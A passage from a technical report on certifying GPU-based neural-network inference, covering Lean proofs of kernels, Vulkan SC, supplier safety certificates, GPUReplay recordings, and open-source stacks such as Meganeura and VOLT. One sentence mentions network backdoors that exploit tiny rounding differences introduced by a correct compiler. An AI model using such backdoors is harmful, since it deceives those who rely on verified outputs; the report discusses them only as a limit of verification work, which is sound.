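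LARK rejected all 42 versions of certified kernels that had been deliberately made faulty, for example by changing a plus to a minus. A rejection alone doesn't prove that a kernel is faulty, because LARK also rejects any kernel for which it can't find a proof.

Checking the proofs in Lean took 18 to 60 minutes per kernel with the four smaller models and 6 to 8 minutes with Opus 5.5, not counting the time the models took to write the proofs. With GLM 5.3, each certified PTX or CUDA kernel for a single operation cost about $73, including failed attempts. These times and costs are reasonable for a library that rarely changes. However, each certificate applies to one set of tensor sizes, so a company whose builds keep selecting new kernels would need many more certificates.

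LARK also processed ten kernels from widely used open-source projects. It certified nine and rejected a softmax kernel from llm.c, a small training program, because of a data race. The race was harmless because the kernel discards the affected value, and LARK certified the kernel after a one-line change.

But Zhang and colleagues had to adapt all ten kernels from the versions people use, and in nine cases the adaptation changed what the kernel computes. One kernel normally multiplies by weights stored in 4 bits, but they removed the step that decodes these weights. Its certificate therefore does not cover quantization, the main reason to use that kernel. They list all these changes, and most are less serious, such as reading 64-bit indices as 32-bit ones.

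LARK doesn't support 8-bit numbers or several instructions that the fastest kernels use on recent NVIDIA GPUs. The PTX kernels in the study were still faster than the best vendor library on 11 of 14 tasks, but two of the 17 PTX kernels had no certificate. The matrices were small, and the result may differ for large ones.

### How much of the path the proofs cover

The table compares these projects with the path from an ONNX file to a running GPU program.

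| Step | What researchers can prove | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning of the ONNX graph | SONNX: verified programs for some operators and for running a graph | Most operators |
| Graph rewrites | TensorRight and Axon: equivalence over real numbers | Rounding, and TensorRT's own rewrites |
| Operation to PTX kernel | RACER and LARK: equivalence over real numbers | Rounding, some recent instructions, closed kernels |
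| PTX to machine code | None of these projects covers it | A published definition of the machine code |
| Loading, memory allocation and launch | None of these projects covers it | Access to the runtime and driver code |

The individual proofs also don't connect to one another, because SONNX defines operators in Why3, while LARK compares kernels with PyTorch functions written in Lean. To connect them, someone would have to prove that the two definitions of a convolution are equivalent, including in how they treat padding and special values.

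Even proving every step of the translation correct over the real numbers would not rule out the backdoors that Chen and colleagues describe, because those backdoors depend on small numerical differences that a correct compiler can introduce.

A complete proof is much closer for a small network that runs on a CPU. A company could generate C code from SONNX's verified operators and compile it with CompCert, which preserves the rounding in the C program. It would still need a bound on the difference between the rounded results and the mathematical specification, and it would have to trust Why3's code generator and the assembler. With TensorRT, it would also have to trust the builder, NVIDIA's kernels and the compiler that produces the machine code.

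## Can a GPU stack be made fit for certification?

The proofs described above do not cover NVIDIA's compiler from PTX to machine code, its driver or its firmware. A developer who wants to use a GPU in a safety-critical product needs other grounds for relying on this software. A simpler interface could make the stack easier to test, a supplier could provide certification evidence, or the developer could replace much of the stack with software small or open enough to review.

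### Vulkan SC

Vulkan is an interface through which programs send graphics and other computations to GPUs from different vendors. The industry consortium Khronos designed it mainly for games and professional design software. In March 2022 Khronos released Vulkan SC 1.0 ("safety critical"), a cut-down version of Vulkan 1.2. NVIDIA's *Using Vulkan SC for Safety-Critical Graphics and Real-time GPU Processing* describes the main changes: developers compile GPU programs before the product ships, applications manage memory statically, and driver makers have fewer functions to implement and test.

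A game may need new GPU programs whenever the player enters a new scene, so an ordinary Vulkan driver contains a compiler. In a car, that compiler could delay an urgent computation, and the manufacturer would have to cover it in the safety case. A neural network normally repeats the same operations, so compiling its GPU programs in advance on the developer's machine has little downside.

According to slides from IEEE (2022), Khronos also removed sparse memory (buffers only partly backed by physical memory) and made shader atomics optional. Atomics let several threads update the same memory location. If threads use them to sum floating-point numbers, the order of the additions can vary from run to run, which can change the rounding.

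*Vulkan SC Overview and Resources*, a summary on NVIDIA's developer forum, lists the elimination of undefined behaviour among the improvements, but this can't cover every mistake an application might make. Vulkan SC still has rules for valid use, and the Khronos overview *Vulkan SC* explains that production drivers need to do little error checking. For example, if an application omits the barrier between two neural network layers, the driver doesn't have to detect that the second layer may read its input too early. Developers can look for such mistakes before release with validation layers, which are optional checks between the application and the driver. But NVIDIA's documentation for DRIVE OS, its system software for vehicles, describes the validation layers in the documented release as incomplete and limited to checking parameters.

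### Loading and running one layer

The dense layer from the ACETONE example has 50 inputs, 10 neurons and a ReLU. To run it on a GPU, the developer writes a short program, called a shader, that assigns each neuron to one thread. A compiler translates the shader into SPIR-V, Vulkan's intermediate code, which corresponds to PTX in CUDA.

The developer then runs the vendor's *pipeline cache compiler*, which translates pipelines for a particular device. A pipeline is a shader together with the settings it needs. CUDA developers can also compile to machine code in advance, but Vulkan SC, unlike CUDA, can't fall back on the driver to compile on the device. If the compiled pipeline doesn't fit the device, start-up fails with an error.

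At start-up, the application supplies its compiled pipelines and declares how many objects of each kind, such as buffers and pipelines, it will need. It can also register a function for the driver to call when the driver detects a fault. If the application declares more objects than the device can hold at once, this start-up step fails. CUDA requires no such declaration, so a program can run for hours before it requests something that the GPU can't provide.

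Next, the application reserves 2,280 bytes of memory for the weights, biases, inputs and outputs, which the driver may round up. Vulkan SC has no function for freeing GPU memory while the device is in use. A CUDA program and the libraries it calls can allocate and free memory at any time.

The application copies the weights into their buffer and records commands that select the pipeline, attach the buffers, start ten threads and make the next layer wait for the outputs. In CUDA, a single call launches the kernel, and the next kernel in the same stream waits automatically. Vulkan SC takes more code, but a reviewer can find each dependency in it.

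For each new input, the application fills the input buffer, submits the list and waits for up to perhaps 5 milliseconds. This time limit lets the application switch to a fallback if the GPU is late, though it doesn't make the GPU finish on time. CUDA's usual call for waiting has no time limit.

A careful CUDA developer could follow most of these rules voluntarily, by shipping only machine code and allocating all memory at startup. With Vulkan SC, the rules also bind the libraries a program uses, and an assessor doesn't have to search the code for exceptions.

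### What Vulkan SC leaves opaque

Embedded Computing Design's *Khronos Releases Vulkan SC 1.0 Open Standard for Safety-Critical Accelerated Graphics* reports that developers can analyse the compiled pipelines to determine their data flow and memory use. This lets them plan memory well, but if the vendor's compiler is closed, they still can't see how it turned SPIR-V into machine code. The same is true of CUDA's translation from PTX to SASS.

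The compiler can also change how the arithmetic is done. Khronos notes that Vulkan and Vulkan SC currently use the same dialects of SPIR-V. In SPIR-V, a compiler may combine a multiplication and an addition into a fused multiply-add unless the developer forbids it by marking the operation NoContraction. Without that mark, code from two vendors' compilers can give results for the dense layer that differ in the last digits.

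NVIDIA promises predictable execution times in its summary of Vulkan SC, and compilation and memory allocation no longer interrupt the work. But Vulkan SC doesn't change the hardware, and gaps in scheduling and memory timing still prevent a sound bound on worst-case execution time (WCET).

Vulkan SC 1.0 also has no neural-network operators, so someone has to write shaders for convolution and the other operations and show that they compute what the source model specifies. Khronos's conformance test suite checks only whether a driver follows the Vulkan SC specification, so passing it does not certify the driver for safety.

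### What suppliers' certificates cover

ISO 26262 grades safety requirements for road vehicles by Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), from A to D, where D is the strictest. The supplier of a GPU stack doesn't know what each car maker will use the stack for, so it can develop the software against assumed requirements, and an independent assessor can examine the result. The customer typically receives a certificate and a safety manual that lists the conditions of use. It then has to show that its own product meets those conditions.

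NVIDIA has shipped production Vulkan SC drivers since August 2022, both in DRIVE OS and in the software for its Jetson computers. In an article that year, NVIDIA claimed that Vulkan SC makes it cheaper to certify a system to standards such as ISO 26262, but it named no certificate, assessor or ASIL for the drivers. It also noted that Jetson applications typically need no formal certification, so having Vulkan SC on a Jetson doesn't mean that safety evidence comes with it.

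The example on NVIDIA's *Vulkan SC* page is a display that shows drivers which objects the car's AI has detected. A certified graphics driver would support the claim that this display works correctly, but not the claim that the network detected the right objects.

In January 2025 NVIDIA announced that version 6.0 of its vehicle operating system would conform to ISO 26262 at ASIL D once the certification was released. The announcement also reported a certificate from the German testing company TÜV SÜD, but it covered NVIDIA's engineering processes for cybersecurity. A car maker would therefore have to ask for the ISO 26262 certificate itself and check whether it names the software version, chip and components used in the product.

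One such component is the edition of TensorRT that NVIDIA offers for safety-critical vehicle software. It has its own runtime, and a developer who builds an engine for it can use only certain layers and number formats. An ASIL for the operating system doesn't automatically apply to this runtime or its kernels, and still less to the builder, which runs on the developer's computer. If the builder stores a wrong weight in an engine, even a reliable runtime will execute the engine with that error. The car maker therefore needs either evidence that covers the builder or its own check of every engine, as the rules for tool qualification require.

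In aviation, authorities normally approve software as part of an aircraft or a piece of equipment, so a software library has no certificate of its own. The supplier sells a package of plans, requirements, traces and test results, which the customer submits with its own evidence. CoreAVI, which makes GPU drivers for aircraft, advertises such packages for DO-178C up to level A. In Electronic Design's *11 Myths About Vulkan*, the company said it was building a machine-learning framework on Vulkan SC, with capabilities comparable to TensorFlow's.

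That is a vendor's statement about a product in development, and it specifies no DO-178C level or evidence for the framework. Even a level A package for the driver would cover the launch of a convolution shader but not the convolution itself. A buyer would need separate evidence for the neural-network library, each operator in use and the GPU model in the aircraft.

This evidence does not necessarily let customers inspect the software. Suppose a pedestrian detector changes some of its decisions after an update. A customer with a certificate but no source code has to ask the supplier whether the new version rounds differently. Having only the source code would let the customer investigate independently, but would leave them without an assessor's judgement to show to an authority. A contract could provide both the certificate and access to the source code.

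### Replacing the stack with a recording

Vulkan SC keeps the compiler out of the product. *GPUReplay* (Park and Lin, 2022) also removes most of the remaining software. The runtime library for Arm's Mali GPUs, which are common in phones, is a 48-megabyte file, and the driver has about 45,000 lines of code. Park and Lin argue that much of a GPU stack exists for graphics, where programs keep sending new and unpredictable work. But AlexNet, an older image classifier, sends the same 45 jobs to a Mali GPU for every picture.

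The developer runs the network once on the complete stack. A modified driver records the values that pass through the GPU's control registers, and copies the GPU memory that contains commands and machine code. The driver doesn't need to interpret that code. On the product, a small program called the replayer loads the copy into memory, writes the same values to the same registers in the same order, and waits for the GPU's signals.

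Repeating the recording exactly would fail because timing varies. While waiting for the GPU to clear its cache, the driver might read a status register 12 times in one run and 15 times in the next. The recorder therefore stores the wait as a single instruction for the replayer to read the register until it has the expected value, or report an error after a time limit. The recorder also lets the GPU run only one job at a time, so that jobs can't finish in a different order. This slowed six test networks by 4% on average.

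The replayer must also replace the old input with a new one, but the closed runtime doesn't reveal where the input is in GPU memory. Park and Lin feed in random numbers during the recording and then search the memory copy for them. A 64 × 64 table of random values is very unlikely to occur anywhere else by chance.

The tests covered 33 neural networks in total, on a Mali G71 and on the GPU of the Raspberry Pi 4. One version of the replayer runs without an operating system and takes up 50 kilobytes, not counting the recordings. Compared with the full stack, inference was 20% faster on average on the Mali, because the CPU had less to do, and 5% slower on the Raspberry Pi.

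To check correctness, Park and Lin replayed each of six networks 2,000 times on the Mali with random inputs, while other programs competed for memory and processor time. The results always matched reference answers from the CPU. Park and Lin also replayed two of these networks 1,000 times each and compared register accesses and memory contents between runs. Only the number of status checks and the job durations varied.

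A recording is attractive for certification because the product runs the same machine code that the developer tested, and neither a builder nor a driver can select a different kernel later. The replayers are about 1,000 to 4,000 lines of code, short enough to review thoroughly. The developer can also record each layer separately, which links every GPU job to a layer of the source model. With one recording per fused layer, inference took 15% longer on average than with one recording for the whole network.

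But the recording preserves the original stack's errors. If the Mali compiler generates wrong instructions for a convolution, the product will execute them on every run. Park and Lin acknowledge this and believe such bugs are rare in production stacks, though they give no figures. The replayer checks that a recording uses only permitted registers and memory, but it can't verify that the commands compute the right function. The rounding and the choice of kernels also come from the original stack and remain as hard to explain as before.

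Timing is another open problem. If the GPU deviates from the recording, the replayer resets it and starts over. MobileNet takes 45 milliseconds per run, so a fault near the end would bring the total to about 90 milliseconds, plus the reset. A deadline would have to allow for that and for the variation in normal runs.

The hardware and firmware normally have to match those used for the recording. Park and Lin transferred recordings from two smaller Mali GPUs to the G71 by adjusting memory settings and a few registers, but they expect transfer from the G71 to the smaller GPUs to be difficult. They think the method could in principle work on separate graphics cards, but it would be harder because these cards interact with the processor in more complicated ways and need larger memory copies. A recorder inside the driver might also miss launches that NVIDIA's libraries send directly to the GPU.

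### Open-source stacks

*Meganeura*, the system introduced earlier that uses one stack for training and deployment, runs on ordinary Vulkan or on Metal, Apple's GPU interface. It has 34,500 lines of Rust and 6,100 lines of GPU code. It fixes the order of operations and assigns all memory before the first run, much as a Vulkan SC application would, but the GPU driver on the user's device still does the final compilation.

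On AMD and Intel hardware, this driver can be open source. The machines in *Meganeura*'s tests used Mesa, a collection of open graphics drivers that includes the compilers from SPIR-V to machine code. An engineer can therefore follow a layer from the graph to the instructions, and only the firmware and the chip remain closed. Mesa also includes NVK, an open Vulkan driver for NVIDIA GPUs, but recent models still need NVIDIA's binary firmware.

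The table gives *Meganeura*'s inference time divided by PyTorch's, as a range over five networks. Values below 1 mean that *Meganeura* was faster.

| GPU | PyTorch used | Strict 32-bit arithmetic | Lower precision allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA RTX 5070 | CUDA | 0.82–2.65 | 1.27–2.87 |
| AMD RX 7900 XT | ROCm | 0.67–1.85 | 0.76–1.80 |
| AMD Radeon 780M | ROCm | 0.72–2.07 | 0.55–2.01 |
| Apple M3 | Metal | 0.93–1.88 | 0.91–1.75 |
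| Intel integrated GPU | CPU only | 0.48–0.74 | 0.50–0.62 |

On AMD's GPUs, the small stack is about as fast as the vendor's for most of the networks, and clearly slower only for ones with many convolutions. On the NVIDIA card, PyTorch was faster for all five networks once both systems could use lower precision. PyTorch is not the usual choice for deployment on NVIDIA hardware, and the small stack would probably trail a TensorRT engine by more. The Intel figures are of little use for comparing speed, because PyTorch couldn't use the GPU there.

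The system's sole author acknowledges its limits. Five networks don't cover all the operators that other models need, and faults are hard to locate when they involve both the generated code and the driver. Vulkan's validation tool also reports an error in the generated SPIR-V, caused by an unresolved problem in another project's library. The outputs were correct on every device, but the author doesn't accept that as proof that the SPIR-V is valid.

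A bug in a program for a virtual-reality headset shows why such caution is necessary. The program reconstructed camera images from a network's internal values. A mistake in the data layout made one operation change only the first token instead of all of them, but the pictures still looked plausible. The author found the error by comparing the values with those from an independent implementation, then had to discard the affected weights and retrain the network.

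*Inside VOLT* (Jeong, Ahn and colleagues, 2025) describes an open-source compiler for Vortex, an open GPU design that extends RISC-V, an instruction set anyone may use. So an engineer can examine the compiler, the definitions of the machine instructions and the hardware design.

Their account also explains a risk in the part of the compiler that NVIDIA keeps closed. All the threads in a warp execute the same instruction together. Suppose a ReLU contains a branch, and four threads hold the values 3, −1, 2 and −5. The compiler inserts an instruction that switches off the second and fourth threads while the first and third keep their values, then switches off the first and third while the other two set theirs to zero. A later stage of the compiler may invert the condition and swap the two branches. This would be harmless on a CPU, but on this GPU the compiler must also adjust the switching instruction,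 or the layer returns 0, −1, 0 and −5 instead of 3, 0, 2 and 0. VOLT corrects such mismatches in a final pass, whose code is public.

Jeong and colleagues ran 32 OpenCL programs and 17 CUDA programs in a simulator of a four-core GPU and checked the outputs against results from a CPU. (OpenCL is a cross-vendor alternative to CUDA.) They compared VOLT's speed only with variants of itself. The results therefore don't show how Vortex would perform against a commercial GPU. They call VOLT a research prototype and leave full support for machine learning to future work, although VOLT can already compile matrix multiplication and attention for related designs.

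VOLT adds about 10,000 lines to existing projects, but a safety assessment would also have to cover the much larger LLVM compiler underneath. Jeong and colleagues cite another Vortex-based project from 2025 whose title describes a "qualifiable" software stack for safety-critical systems. A stack is "qualifiable" if someone could prepare the necessary evidence, even if no assessor has accepted that evidence.

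### Comparing the options

| Option | What an engineer can inspect | Speed | Hardware | Certification evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary TensorRT | Build records at the level of layers | Usually very fast | NVIDIA GPUs | The customer has to produce it |
| NVIDIA's vehicle software | No more than with ordinary TensorRT, unless a contract allows it | Depends on the permitted layers | NVIDIA's vehicle computers | ASIL D announced for the operating system; TensorRT's coverage needs checking |
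| Vulkan SC with CoreAVI's software | Application code and memory plan; more if the contract allows it | Depends on the shaders | GPUs that CoreAVI supports | DO-178C packages for drivers; the neural-network library needs separate evidence |
| GPUReplay | The replayer and the recorded register accesses, but not the meaning of the machine code | On average 20% faster to 5% slower than the full stack | The recorded GPU model; tests on two integrated GPUs | None |
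| *Meganeura* with Mesa | Everything above the firmware | 0.55 to 2.07 times PyTorch's time on AMD | Mainly AMD and Intel GPUs | None |
| VOLT with Vortex | Compiler and hardware design | Simulation only | Vortex and related designs | None |

NVIDIA's vehicle software is probably the only realistic choice in the table for a car maker with a large neural network for its cameras and a fixed launch date. With the research systems, the company would have to write the requirements, tests and safety manual itself, and repeat part of that work whenever Mesa or LLVM changed. For a small network, that effort would be better spent on generated C code for a CPU, which already has analysis tools and a verified compiler.

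A developer could also combine these approaches, for example by compiling shaders in advance with Mesa's open compiler and replaying the result on an AMD GPU. The developer could then inspect how the compiler produced each kernel, and the product would contain neither the compiler nor most of the driver. Someone would first have to build a recorder for that GPU, and then convince an assessor that the firmware and hardware behave as the replay requires.
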